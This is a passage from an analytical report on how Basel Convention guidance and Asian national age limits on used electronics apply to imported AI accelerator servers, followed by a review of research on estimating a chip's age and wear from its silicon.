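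Under the compromise, a server that is not waste in one country can become waste when it enters another. Under the 2018 draft, if one party considered used equipment hazardous waste, both the exporting and importing parties were to follow the waste procedure. The United States had objected that a country must first define the equipment as hazardous waste in its own law and notify the Convention's secretariat. The later text moved towards that position. According to the Convention's questions and answers, the shared duty applies when a party considers the equipment e-waste and has notified the others.

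### The American objection, applied to servers

The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it. Parties may not trade controlled waste with a non-party unless a separate agreement covers the trade, so American exporters have a strong interest in how the guidelines distinguish used equipment from waste. *U.S. comments on the draft technical guidelines on transboundary movements* (2017) rejected the use of age and residual life on several grounds.

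One objection was that the date of manufacture is often unknown. This is convincing for a container of mixed televisions and kettles, but much less so for data-centre servers. A large operator has purchase orders and serial numbers, and the chip model and any production dates stored in the server narrow down its age further. The objection is somewhat stronger once the servers have passed through several dealers, because the paperwork may be gone and the machines may contain parts from different years. If a 2021 server has a GPU made in 2024, for example, someone has to decide which date counts.

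The US officials also argued that a single residual lifetime for all used equipment would be impractical because refurbishment significantly extends a product's life. This is partly true of servers, which may run for years after a workshop replaces their fans, power supplies and failed GPUs. But replacing a fan does not undo wear in the silicon, and whether that wear can be measured is a separate question that requires experiments.

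Their strongest argument was that residual life is nearly impossible to define for whole categories of equipment. Good records of a server's past do not help, because the rule requires predicting its remaining life. For AI accelerators, that also depends on electricity prices and on how good the next generation of chips is. The officials added that neither age nor residual life indicates whether equipment is useful. The demand for rebuilt A100s in 2025, five years after the model's launch, supports their point.

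The same comments criticised other signs of waste, including damaged appearance, a low price and the lack of a market, as difficult for governments to apply. Price and market are easier to check for popular accelerators than for most second-hand goods, since dealers advertise these accelerators openly. An inspector could compare the invoice price with current offers for working units of the same model, though a small discount would be weak evidence of waste.

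### Repair, and the European rule

With age left to national law, repair became the main dispute. In *Let's Fix the Basel e-Waste Guidelines Once and for All* (2022), the Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the dumping of e-waste, argues that authorities can "look the other way" whenever an exporter claims that scrap is going for repair. The trade publication Resource Recycling (2019) reported that the group's stricter proposal would count equipment that is not fully functional as waste if any part of it is going for disposal or recycling. American officials had taken the opposite position in 2017 comments on the draft guidelines, warning that treating reusable goods as waste would burden legitimate repair and discourage reuse.

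The guidelines require more than the campaigners say, since the exporter needs a contract with the workshop as well as a claim that the goods are for repair. But a port officer cannot easily tell whether the workshop will repair 200 dead GPUs or keep the best 20 and scrap the rest, and the workshop's report arrives only after the goods have gone. According to Recycling Magazine's *International e-Waste Export Guideline Deemed Unready*, this exemption for repair is why the guidelines were not approved in full in 2019.

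This matters for accelerators because refurbishers buy faulty boards. Under a strict test of function, many of those boards would count as waste, even if a skilled workshop could repair them. The current guidelines let a dealer with a proper contract ship them as products, unless national law forbids it.

The European Union's rule for direct reuse also depends on whether equipment works. Guidelines agreed in February 2017 (European Union, 2017) give member states' common reading of the waste-shipment law then in force, taking the Basel text into account. According to the European Commission's copy, authorities apply the special evidence rules only when they suspect that a shipment of used equipment is really waste. The holder must then have evidence that it is not waste, including test records showing that the equipment works. An old server that passes its tests therefore has a much better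 case for being treated as used equipment than a recent one that does not start.

### What goes to the next conference

An expert group is due to submit updated guidelines to the next Conference of the Parties, COP-18, in Panama in 2027. But by June 2026 only two parties had sent comments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 June 2026* (2026), and governments extended the deadline for reporting practical tests to 30 September. The EU said an update was not a priority because nobody had submitted new test results, as the Council of the European Union's *Fifteenth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention* (2026) records.

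The conference will also consider separate guidance on identifying e-waste under the categories introduced in 2025. At the June meeting, Indonesia asked for concrete examples to help frontline officers, and Mexico warned against differing interpretations of equipment that still works. Concrete examples and a consistent interpretation would both help an officer inspecting a pallet of servers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports no move to bring back a common age limit.

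Exporters therefore have to find out each destination's age limit themselves. The Basel Convention's secretariat publishes the conditions countries apply to used equipment, but its *E-waste and used equipment* page lists submissions from only the European Union and Costa Rica.

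## National age limits on imported used electronics in Asia

Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand limit the age of at least some used equipment that companies import, while Singapore and Hong Kong consider whether it works and has a market. The Asian Network Secretariat's *Summary of Import Regulations of UEEE in Asian Countries* (2025) is the most convenient comparison of the rules for used electrical and electronic equipment (UEEE). It is a table for governments that cooperate against illegal waste shipments. The secretariat compiled it mostly from workshop presentations, so an importer would still need to check the law.

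Nearly all of the limits concern manufacturing age rather than operating age.

### Malaysia's five-year limit

Malaysia's guidelines require equipment imported for reuse or refurbishment to be five years old or less. Equipment imported for repair has no fixed age limit, but it must still be under warranty, and the importer must be an authorised partner of the original manufacturer. The warranty condition could catch some diverted servers, since Nvidia says it does not support restricted products.

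For reuse, the importer needs a certificate of inspection showing that the equipment works. A public authority, a certification body or "any other relevant agency" can issue it. For refurbishment, where the goods may be broken, the importer instead provides a contract between the exporter and the workshop, the workshop's licences and a description of the process.

Malaysia also requires every shipment to have a packing list with the brand, model, serial number, year of manufacture, condition and date of inspection. The Basel guidelines include an identification number and a year only "if available", but the Malaysian conditions have no such exception. An importer of unlabelled servers would therefore have trouble meeting the conditions, even before the chips were inspected.

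The packing list gives only the year of manufacture, which is too coarse for a five-year limit. In December 2026, a server made in January 2021 is almost six years old and one made in December 2021 has only just reached five, but both are listed as "2021". If the officer subtracts 2021 from 2026, both pass. If she counts from the actual production date, the older one fails, but she can't tell from the list which one it is. Some servers can report full production dates for their GPUs and boards once they are switched on.

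The guidelines apply to used equipment "or its components", so they probably cover a bare GPU baseboard as well as a complete server. The customs order lists the goods that need a permit by tariff code, so an importer would have to look up the codes for both. The boundary between equipment and components may also change. According to the *Country Update* (2025) from Malaysia's Department of Environment, the department issues the permits for used equipment and is still studying how to define equipment, components and fractions (the materials left after dismantling). The main study runs through 2026 and 2027.

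### The earlier limit of three years

In January 2008 the limit was three years. Malaysia's Department of Environment's *Guidelines for the Classification of Used Electrical and Electronic Equipment in Malaysia* set out six questions for deciding whether something was e-waste:

1. Is it on a list of exempt goods?
2. Is it going for recycling, recovery or disposal?
3. Is it more than three years old?
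4. Is it going for direct reuse?
5. Have tests found a fault?
6. Has a recognised body in the exporting country certified the test results?

If the answer to the third question, about age, was yes, the equipment was e-waste and could not be imported, even if it worked perfectly.

The drafting was poor, however. The first question exempted working assemblies and circuit boards meant for direct reuse. Read literally, this exempted a working four-year-old server before the importer reached the question about age. Another paragraph reversed the limit by defining imported equipment as e-waste if it was "not more than" three years old. Importers of exempt goods still had to apply to the department, so its officials could presumably correct for both errors.

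The fault tests suited ordinary computers. Equipment counted as faulty if it did not power up, lacked a working motherboard, failed its own start-up checks or could not communicate with its host. A server with two of its eight GPUs dead might well pass all of these tests.

By October 2023 Malaysia had newer guidelines. *Malasia #6454 (v.3)* (2023), a World Trade Organization record of the country's import licensing, lists them as the legal basis for the permits. The age limit has risen from three years to five. In December 2026, nearly all H100s from 2023 would be too old under the former limit but acceptable under the present one.

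### What the 2026 ban on e-waste changed

In February 2026, an anti-corruption task force announced a complete ban on e-waste imports. The customs order that put e-waste on the list of absolutely prohibited goods took effect on 1 April, according to The Star's *Absolute ban on e-waste imports effective April 1, says Customs* (2026).

Before Malaysia banned all e-waste imports, e-waste was on a conditional list, and the head of the Department of Environment could exempt particular imports (Kamel, 2026, *Malaysia Fully Bans E-Waste Imports, Ending All Exemptions*). In January, before the ban, anti-corruption officers arrested the department's director-general and his deputy over alleged corruption and abuse of power in e-waste management. Malaysia's Ministry of Natural Resources and Environmental Sustainability stated in a written answer to parliament, *Pemberitahuan Pertanyaan Dewan Rakyat*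 (2026), that it had never approved an import of e-waste.

Malaysia still seems to allow imports of used equipment that meets the guidelines. WTO's *Malaysia* (2026), a list of trade restrictions that the government submitted in July, still includes licensing for used electrical and electronic equipment and gives no end date. The ban had taken effect more than three months earlier. The US International Trade Administration describes the ban as covering used electronics "for recycling or disposal". Kamel reads it more broadly and warns that many devices past the end of their life may now count as e-waste, "functional or not". The government's list is better evidence of the law, though it doesn't show how readily the department grants permits.

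The ban matters to importers of old servers mainly because officials can no longer exempt a server once they have classed it as e-waste. The 2008 guidelines expressly class over-age equipment as e-waste. If officials still take that view, a working A100 server could fall under an absolute ban because of its age alone.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam

Thailand's age limit is three years for most used equipment and five for copying machines and their parts. According to the Asian Network Secretariat, the limit applies to imports for refurbishment, but its entry lists only copiers and their accessories as acceptable for that purpose, so it is unclear what equipment could enter under the three-year limit. Importers who want to reuse equipment must show a special need for it. Spare parts must keep their original form and replace broken ones. Goods for repair may enter temporarily, with a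 guarantee of re-export.

It is also uncertain whether the Thai rule covers servers. The rule dates from 2007 and lists 32 kinds of equipment and 31 kinds of parts, each with a tariff heading. The list in *仏暦二五五〇年・危険物である使用済み電気機具及び電子機器の輸入許可要件についての工場局告示*, a translation by the Japanese trade agency JETRO, begins with refrigerators, televisions and radios. An importer would have to check the rest of the list for a heading that covers servers or circuit boards.

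Thailand expanded its separate ban on e-waste imports from 428 to 463 items in June 2025, and the list includes faulty circuit boards, according to The Nation's *Thailand Enforces Sweeping Ban on Electronic Waste Imports*. Kasikorn Research Center, a Thai research firm, explained in 2020 that customs statistics use the code 800 for used electronics and 899 for e-waste within the same tariff chapters. Imports under the two codes came to $59.7 million in 2019, of which $0.6 million was e-waste. A working baseboard and a dead one can therefore differ by a single code on the customs form, which the importer fills in.

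Indonesia limits imports of used capital goods, meaning goods that a business uses to produce something, to those no more than five years from their year of production. The goods must also be on an official list, still work and have the "latest specification". Only companies that will use the goods themselves, or that recondition them in a customs-controlled zone, may import them, which excludes a dealer who wants to stock used servers for resale. If officials took "latest specification" literally, they could refuse a three-year-old H100, though it is within the age limit, because Nvidia now sells faster chips.

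Vietnam has two rules that could apply to a server. One allows imports of used machinery up to ten years old, or up to 20 in certain fields, if it meets Vietnamese technical standards or, where there are none, those of South Korea or a G7 country. The other bans listed used information-technology products of any age, including computers, printers, mobile phones and screens. Servers share a tariff heading with desktop computers, so the ban may well cover them, but the secretariat's summary does not specify whether it does. A bare accelerator board is less likely to count as a computer, though the importer would still have to check its tariff code.

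Myanmar, also in the same table, comes closest to testing for wear. Used machines imported there must have been used for no more than ten years, retain at least 80% of their capacity, and have an inspection certificate issued in the six months before shipment. If capacity meant the share of working GPUs, an eight-GPU server with one dead GPU would pass at 87.5%, and one with two dead GPUs would fail at 75%. However, the importer must use the machine directly in production and may not resell it.

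### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore requires a report from an authorised inspection firm in the exporting country confirming that all the equipment is in good working condition. The importer must also show that there is a ready market for it and declare that no country on the route treats it as waste. To import equipment for repair, the importer needs a contract with the manufacturer and its own repair facility.

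Hong Kong relies more on the trader, who should test the equipment before shipping and give the Environmental Protection Department the test reports on request. The equipment must have all its essential parts, adequate packing and a regular second-hand market. Heavy wear that makes the equipment harder to sell counts against it. Obsolete goods with no market in the destination, such as video recorders, cannot qualify.

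Neither set of criteria includes a production date or a serial number. An unlabelled A100 server could qualify in either place if all eight GPUs passed their tests and it already had a buyer. However, Hong Kong advises traders to confirm with the exporting and importing authorities, including those for customs and commerce, that they may legally trade the goods. For a server from California, that check should lead the trader to BIS and its export controls.

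### Three servers in December 2026

Suppose an importer has three working eight-GPU servers on 15 December 2026. The factory finished the A100 server in February 2021, the H100 server in June 2023 and the B300 server in September 2025. Suppose also that the paperwork is complete and that each rule in the table applies to servers.

| Rule | A100 server (5 years 10 months) | H100 server (3 years 6 months) | B300 server (1 year 3 months) |
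|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, reuse or refurbishment: five years | Too old, unless officials count only calendar years | Passes | Passes |
| Malaysia, repair: under warranty | Probably fails | Depends on the contract | Probably passes |
| Malaysia before the change: three years | Too old | Too old | Passes |
| Thailand, refurbishment: three years | Too old | Too old, unless officials count only calendar years | Passes |
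| Indonesia: five years from production year, latest specification | At the age limit; probably fails on specification | Passes on age; may fail on specification | Passes |
| Vietnam, machinery: ten years | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vietnam, listed IT products: banned | Banned if it counts as a computer | The same | The same |
| Singapore: works and has a market | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hong Kong: works and has a market | Passes | Passes | Passes |

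The B300 server meets every age limit, while the A100 server has the most trouble meeting them. Export controls target faster chips, so they rank the two in the opposite order. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the American threshold of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times as high, and the B300 is faster still. A Malaysian port could therefore turn away a lawful shipment of old A100s and admit diverted B300s whose paperwork appeared to be in order.

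The age limits are meant to keep out junk, and they cannot double as a check for smuggling. Smugglers can also avoid them by never describing the goods as used, as seems to have happened in the cases prosecuted in the United States.

### Applying a limit when the labels are gone

An officer who knows the chip model sometimes doesn't need a production date. The H100 and B300 launched too recently for any unit to be more than five years old in December 2026, so of the A100, H100 and B300, only an A100 could be over or under Malaysia's five-year limit. Under a three-year limit, an H100 could also be over or under. Launch dates show only the maximum age of the chips, and the server around them may be older.

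An inspector can also use an accelerator's model to interpret a scratched label. Someone selling A100s from 2020 has a reason to hide the year, because an accurate packing list would keep the chips out of Malaysia. Nobody needs to hide the age of a B300, so if its labels are missing, the inspector can set aside evasion of the age limit and consider ordinary loss, refurbishment or diversion.

In practice, she would probably stop the unlabelled pallet because of its paperwork. If the importer leaves the serial numbers off the packing list, the application is incomplete. If he includes them, she can't check them against the machines without switching the machines on. The same problem arises whether a smuggler removed the labels or an honest refurbisher lost them.

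### How officers establish age, and how often they are wrong

No one seems to have published an error rate for age checks in any of these countries, or a study of how officers carry them out.

The best figures come from Malaysia and cover e-waste in general. The ministry told parliament that customs, port and environment officials inspected 1,241 containers between 2021 and 2025, found e-waste in 701 of them (56%), and had sent 428 back. It did not say how many of the 701 failed because of age, or how officials determined the contents' age. The 56% figure does not measure accuracy, because officials presumably opened containers they already suspected, and it leaves out any e-waste in containers they never opened. On average, they inspected less than one container a day, while Kamel reports that more than 41,000 move through Malaysia's ports daily.

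Much of the illegal trade never reaches an age check. Smugglers often declare e-waste as raw materials, according to Mongabay's *Malaysia implements total e-waste import ban to curb toxic trade* (2026), and a senior border official at Port Klang told the outlet that the number of containers makes detection hard. The news site Reccessary reported that a container declared as tin ore caught fire there in July 2026, and firefighters found it full of e-waste. Officers can recognize this kind of false declaration without knowing when the electronics were made. Indonesia seized more than 70 containers of e-waste on Batam Island in late 2025, and the four it sent back to the United States in January carried used computers, hard drives and circuit boards, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia bans e-waste imports, vows to end illegal dumping* (2026).

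When importers honestly declare goods as used, the rules leave most of the work of checking their age to someone other than the port officer. Singapore relies on an inspector in the exporting country, and Malaysia accepts a certificate from various bodies. The port officer checks a document and perhaps a label, so the officer's accuracy depends largely on that of the inspector or certifying body.

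India goes further, with a checklist from its Ministry of Environment (2017) that calls for a chartered engineer in the exporting country to certify the manufacturing date, serial number and residual life of used equipment. The engineer can copy the date and serial number from a server's records, but certifying residual life requires judging how worn the chips are, which labels and packing lists don't show.

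## Experiments that estimate a chip's age from its silicon

To certify how much life a used server has left, an engineer must measure the wear in its chips. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade, mainly because counterfeiters take old chips off scrapped circuit boards and sell them as new. *Estimating Operational Age of an Integrated Circuit* (Chowdhury, Guin and colleagues, 2021) reports that these recycled chips account for almost 80% of reported counterfeiting incidents.

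Most of the resulting tests look for any sign of use, which is what a buyer of supposedly new chips wants to know. They could also help a customs officer, because a smuggler might describe new chips as retired stock, and a test that found no wear would cast doubt on that claim. Applying an age limit or estimating remaining life requires a number of hours or years, which is much harder to get from silicon.

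### How transistors and wires wear out

A transistor is a switch that lets current flow through a channel in the silicon when the voltage on its gate reaches a level called the threshold voltage. Wear usually raises this threshold. *Detection of Fraudulently Recycled Integrated Circuits*, a doctoral thesis (Dimopoulos, 2025), describes the main causes.

Bias temperature instability happens while a transistor is switched on. Electric charge builds up where the channel meets the thin insulating layer under the gate, and the threshold voltage rises. Heat and higher voltages speed this up, though researchers do not fully understand the mechanism. Part of the shift fades once the power is off.

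Hot carrier injection happens when a strong electric field accelerates electrons enough that some enter the insulating layer and damage it. It matters less than bias temperature instability at first but grows faster over time. In one study that Dimopoulos cites, it accounted for almost half of the total threshold shift. The damage does not fade when the chip is unpowered, although heat can partly reverse it.

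Electromigration affects the metal wires between transistors. Dense currents push metal atoms along until they leave a gap or pile up against a neighbouring wire. A wire's resistance hardly changes until the gap covers well over half its width, so this wear is hard to detect early. The insulating layer can also break down suddenly and start to conduct, but the timing is too random to indicate a chip's age reliably.

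A higher threshold slows a circuit because each transistor passes less current when it is on. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025) uses this formula for processor cores:

frequency now = frequency when new × (1 − ΔV / (V − Vth))

Here V is the supply voltage, Vth is the threshold voltage and ΔV is the rise in the threshold voltage. With a supply of 0.9 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, a rise of 0.03 volts in the threshold lowers the frequency by 5%.

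The same rise has a far larger effect on leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off. Leakage falls exponentially as the threshold rises. At room temperature it is roughly proportional to

e^(−Vth / (a × 0.026 volts))

where a depends on how the factory made the transistor. If a is 1.5, the rise of 0.03 volts cuts leakage by about 54%. An old chip therefore wastes less power when idle than it did when new, and a test of leakage can pick up wear that barely affects speed.

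An ordinary benchmark would probably show neither change. Manufacturers rate a chip below the top speed it could reach when new, leaving a margin for wear called a guardband. An H100 whose circuits had slowed by 5% could therefore still run at its rated speed. In their survey *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that fixed margins are no longer enough because of growing demand for performance and energy efficiency.

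### Ring oscillators

A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. With an odd number of inverters, the loop never settles and oscillates at a frequency that drops as the transistors wear. Designers put two identical loops side by side. One runs, or at least stays under voltage, whenever the chip is on, while the other stays off until someone takes a reading. Because the loops are neighbours, they share most manufacturing variations and the same temperature during the test, so the difference between their frequencies mostly reflects wear.

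One design, the Silicon Odometer, measures how much slower the worn loop runs than the fresh one by counting the cycles the fresh loop completes before the worn one falls a cycle behind. The count is 100 if the worn loop is 1% slower and 50 if it is 2% slower.

In *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014) tested paired oscillators in simulation and on real test chips, and the oscillators identified used chips in both. The test chips were made with a 90 nm process, an older generation of manufacturing technology than the 7 nm process used for the A100 and the 4 nm process used for the H100.

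Dimopoulos reviews a series of later designs, all simulated at 90 nm, that reportedly detect much shorter use. One kept every transistor in the working loop under constant stress and could recognise three days of use with error rates of about 0.5%, which rose to about 10% with larger manufacturing variations. Two versions that chose or averaged among several pairs of oscillators detected two hours of use with error rates below 1%, but Dimopoulos considers these results optimistic, partly because it is unclear how much manufacturing variation the simulations assumed.

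Sources also disagree somewhat about how much of the wear lasts. Dimopoulos writes that bias temperature instability "largely reverses" after the power goes off, which would be a serious problem for testing GPUs that have sat in a warehouse. *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*, by Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, reports more encouraging measurements. The team built a 28 nm chip with 60 pairs of oscillators and wore some of them out at well above the normal voltage. After 36 hours at room temperature, oscillators held in a fixed state retained 81% of their wear, and those that had been switching retained 89%. However, these figures come from the harshest stress, and 36 hours is short compared with months in storage.

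In tests by Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues, strong heating removed most of the wear, so a low reading does not prove that a chip is new. To expose such tampering, they propose adding a second set of oscillators that the factory deliberately wears out. If these have recovered more than expected, someone has probably heated the chip.

They also suggest comparing an oscillator that mainly suffers bias temperature instability with one that suffers extra hot carrier damage. The two kinds of wear respond differently to time and voltage, so two readings could in principle show both how long and how hard the chip ran. On the 28 nm chip, the two responses were probably too similar for an accurate estimate, and the researchers would need to redesign the second oscillator to make them more distinct.

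### Counters and wires that fail on schedule

Zhang and Tehranipoor's other sensor counts clock cycles, or the number of times certain wires switch, instead of measuring wear, and saves the total in antifuses. An antifuse starts out as an insulator and permanently becomes a conductor when the chip applies a high enough voltage, so the total is hard to lower. Zhang and Tehranipoor report that the stored total identifies chips that have been used for even a very short time, though the test-chip results in their summary concern only the oscillators.

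A counter is the most direct way to measure operating hours, and it needs no reading from when the chip was new because it starts at zero. But Kim, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy* that it records the same total for a cool chip and a hot one, although the hot one wears faster. This is a weakness for a buyer estimating remaining service life but hardly matters to an inspector who only wants the hours. Counting in finer steps also takes up more of the chip.

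An inspector of A100s or H100s is likely to have only one counter of this kind, the "Time Run" figure in Nvidia's management software, which is a rougher guide because it records driver time.

Kim and colleagues propose using electromigration for long periods instead. Their sensor contains groups of thin wires, each designed to start failing after a set time, such as one year or ten. When a group's resistance has risen by 10%, the chip has reached that age. They use an oscillator only for short periods, because its frequency changes more slowly as the chip ages. Their results come from simulations, and Dimopoulos doubts that designers can control the timing of such failures closely, since electromigration is partly random.

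### Discharge time and quiescent current

Many chips save power by disconnecting idle sections from the supply. The voltage inside a disconnected section then drains through leakage. As the transistors wear, leakage falls and the voltage takes longer to drain, so a small counter can measure wear by timing the discharge.

In *Recycled IC Detection through Aging Sensor*, Rossi, Tenentes and colleagues simulated how discharge time increases with age at 32 nm. According to the abstract, it more than triples after a month and rises more than sevenfold after a year. The paper's worked example, a chain of 21 inverters, gives smaller increases of just over twofold after a month and 5.4-fold after a year. Either set of increases would be easy to detect. By comparison, the ordinary signal delay in the worked example rose by less than 6% in the first month and 22% in the first year.

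Rossi and colleagues also simulated 1,000 fresh and 1,000 month-old circuits with random variations in threshold. The slowest fresh circuit drained in about 225 nanoseconds and the fastest aged one in about 456, so the two groups did not overlap. The researchers call this margin more than four orders of magnitude better than the margin for signal delay, but they are comparing nanoseconds of discharge with picoseconds of delay. In relative terms, the gap is about 100% for discharge time and 5% for delay, so discharge time is still about 20 times better.

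In simulations of a commercial 22 nm process, Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues found much smaller changes than Rossi's (*Differential Aging Sensor using Sub-threshold Leakage Current to Detect Recycled ICs*). At 25°C, the discharge time of a 51-stage oscillator rose by 15% after 15 days and 60% after three years. The difference suggests that an inspector could not apply one chip design's calibration to another. The sensor compares each reading with one stored in the chip's memory at the factory. According to the paper, it is meant to detect whether someone has used a chip, not for how long.

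Quiescent current, or IDDQ, is the current a chip draws when none of its signals are switching. Most of it is leakage, which falls as the chip wears, so IDDQ falls too. An inspector can measure it from outside the chip, so Chowdhury and colleagues' method needs no added hardware and could in principle work on chips already in circulation.

The difficulty is that two new chips of the same design can leak very different amounts. Chowdhury and colleagues deal with this by making each chip its own reference. Some transistors are on more often than others and wear faster. The tester applies one input pattern that makes the leakage flow mainly through heavily worn transistors, giving a current I1, and another that makes it flow mainly through lightly worn ones, giving I2. The score is

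ΔI = (I2 − I1) / (I2 + I1) × 100%

As the chip wears, current I1 falls faster than current I2, so the score rises. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of most factors that change both currents equally, such as the temperature during the test.

Researchers simulated eight small benchmark circuits at 32 nm, each under four assumptions about manufacturing variation. For a circuit called c432, the highest score when new was 3.45% and the lowest after six months of use was 5.89%, so a cut-off between the two would separate new circuits from used ones. The same was true of the other seven circuits.

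The same numbers show that the method reveals little about hours of use. For the circuit c880, one version scored 6.58% after six months and another scored only 6.29% after a year, so an inspector who judged age by score would rank them in the wrong order.

An accelerator would be much harder to test than these circuits. Someone with the chip's design has to choose the two patterns by simulating thousands of inputs, or by measuring new and artificially aged chips, so the officer would need Nvidia's help. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that small changes can disappear in the total leakage of a very large circuit. Adding up the wear of many transistors might help, but they had not tested this. On an ordinary GPU board, the power reading also includes other components, so a tester would have to isolate the supply to the chip.

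### Memory start-up patterns

Processors contain static random-access memory (SRAM), in which each cell has a pair of inverters, each driving the other. When the power comes on, the cell settles to 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between the two inverters. Many cells settle to the same value every time, so engineers also use start-up patterns to identify individual chips. Other cells are more evenly balanced, and wear can change which value they usually settle to.

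In *A Zero-cost Approach to Detect Recycled SoC Chips Using Embedded SRAM*, Guo, Rahman and colleagues looked for memory cells whose start-up values were likely to flip with wear. They powered up each memory repeatedly at room temperature and at 80°C, because heat shifts the cells in a similar way to ageing, and recorded the cells that changed. If enough of those cells had flipped in a later test at room temperature, they classed the memory as used.

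Researchers tested four real memories on development boards, before and after five hours of use at raised temperature and voltage. When the test used about 100 to 1,000 selected cells and repeated start-ups, no aged memory passed as new, and the average of the two error rates was at most 3%. The results depended heavily on the choice of cells. With 13,890 cells, one aged memory passed as new 98% of the time.

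This is evidence, but four memories are a small sample, and five hours of accelerated wear do not correspond to any stated number of months in a data centre. The method also requires a record of each memory taken when it was new, so an officer could not use it on an H100 that has no such record. It would not work on the high-bandwidth memory beside a GPU either, because that memory stores data as charge in capacitors rather than in pairs of inverters.

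### How precisely wear can give an age

Suppose that bias temperature instability causes all the wear. If s is the shift in threshold and t is the time under stress, then

s = C × t^n

where C depends on the chip, its temperature and its voltage. Dimopoulos gives a usual range for n of about 0.1 to 0.2, and 1/6 is a convenient value within it.

This curve rises steeply and then flattens. The CPU study cited above assumes a worst-case frequency loss of 30% over ten years for a 22 nm processor. If that loss followed the curve exactly, the processor would lose 13.5% in the first month, 20% by the end of the first year and 29.5% by the end of the ninth. A tester could easily tell a new chip from a month-old one, but would have to detect a difference of half a percentage point to tell a nine-year-old chip from a ten-year-old one.

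Solving the formula for time gives

t = (s / C)^(1/n) = (s / C)^6

so every error in the shift goes up to the sixth power. If the measured shift is 5% too high, the estimated age is 1.05^6 ≈ 1.34 times the true one, an error of 34%. If it is 5% too low, the estimate is 26% too low. For a GPU that had really run for 17,500 hours, or two years, the result could be anything from about 12,900 to 23,500 hours.

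Without a reading from when the chip was new, it is hard to measure the slowdown to within even 5% of its true value. If wear has slowed a GPU by 5%, and new GPUs of the same model differ from the average speed by up to 1%, a tester who does not know this GPU's original speed could put the slowdown anywhere between 4% and 6%, an error of up to 20% either way. Estimated age scales with the sixth power of the slowdown, so two years of use could look like six months or six years (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26 and 1.2^6 ≈ 2.99).

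Hot-carrier damage grows faster with time, which makes age estimates somewhat less sensitive to measurement error. *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*, a shorter paper by Alnuayri's group, simulates both kinds of wear and finds a frequency loss of 5% after 15 days and 23.7% after three years at 25°C. These figures imply an n of about 0.36, so a 5% error in the shift causes an error of only about 14% in the age.

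Temperature and voltage are the bigger problem, because C depends on both and someone testing an unfamiliar chip knows neither. In simulations by Alnuayri and colleagues, discharge time rose by 60% after three years at 25°C and by the same amount after one month at 100°C. A tester who had the reading but no temperature history could therefore misjudge the chip's age by a factor of 36. Few GPUs stay at either extreme, but even at 75°C discharge time rose almost as much in about three months.

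Voltage had a similar effect. Three years at 0.8 volts and 25°C raised the discharge time by 18%, about as much as three or four weeks at 0.9 volts. GPUs change their voltage and clock speed with their workload, so a tester would also need a record of that workload.

If each of the eight GPUs in a server has an independent error of 5% in its reading, averaging the readings reduces the error to about 1.8%, and the error in age from 34% to about 11%. Averaging doesn't reduce the error from the unknown temperature, which the eight GPUs largely shared. The average will also be misleading if a workshop has replaced one of the GPUs.

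Dimopoulos applies the same idea to whole batches. His sensor, which he simulated at 65 nm, relies on hot carrier damage because that damage persists when the power is off. A random sample of 130 chips was enough to show that a batch was used, with a 1% risk of wrongly classifying a new batch as used. That many GPUs would require 17 eight-GPU servers, so the approach might suit a large shipment if the GPUs had such a sensor.

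### New or used, hours of use, and date of manufacture

An inspector might want a test to tell new chips from used ones, estimate hours of use, or determine when a chip was made. The methods differ widely in what they can do and what they require.

| Method | Built into the chip? | Reading from when new? | Evidence | New or used? | Hours of use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired ring oscillators | Yes | The unused oscillator replaces it | Measured at 90 nm and 28 nm, and simulated | Yes | Roughly, if temperature and voltage are known |
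| Antifuse counter | Yes | No | Analysis of stored counts | Yes | Yes, but ignores heat |
| Electromigration wires | Yes | Yes, or a reference wire | Simulated | After long use | In coarse steps |
| Discharge time | Yes | Yes, from the same chip or a similar one | Simulated at 32 nm and 22 nm | Yes | No |
| Quiescent current | No | A cut-off from new chips or simulation | Simulated at 32 nm | Yes, after six months | No |
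| Memory start-up | No, if the memory is readable | Yes, from the same chip | Measured on four memories | Yes | Not tested |

None of these methods has determined when a chip was made. Transistors hardly wear in storage, so a wear test could not enforce an import limit such as Malaysia's.

The deliberately worn oscillators in Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues' design come closest to measuring calendar age. They begin to recover once the factory wears them out, whether or not anyone uses the chip, so the amount of recovery could in principle show how much time has passed since then. Storage temperature would affect the result, and the experiment followed recovery at room temperature for only a day and a half. Reading a production date stored in the server is much simpler.

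### Tests on AI accelerators

No published experiment appears to have estimated the operating hours or manufacturing age of an A100, H100 or B300 from its silicon. The measured results come from small test chips and development boards. Nobody has shown that the same methods work on a 4 nm processor with tens of billions of transistors.

Recent research on newer chips mostly concerns how ageing affects them. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) finds that realistic temperature differences across an advanced chip can greatly increase uneven wear. An inspector relying on a sensor in a cool corner could therefore underestimate the wear elsewhere. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines the errors that occur when a neural network runs on worn hardware, and ways to make the network more tolerant of them.

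Some of the research on memory covers FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors in modern processors. In *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025) model how ageing affects start-up fingerprints in chips that use these transistors. *On-Chip Sensor to Monitor Aging Evolution in FinFET-Based Memories* concerns a sensor that designers would have to include before manufacture, so it would not help with GPUs already on the second-hand market.

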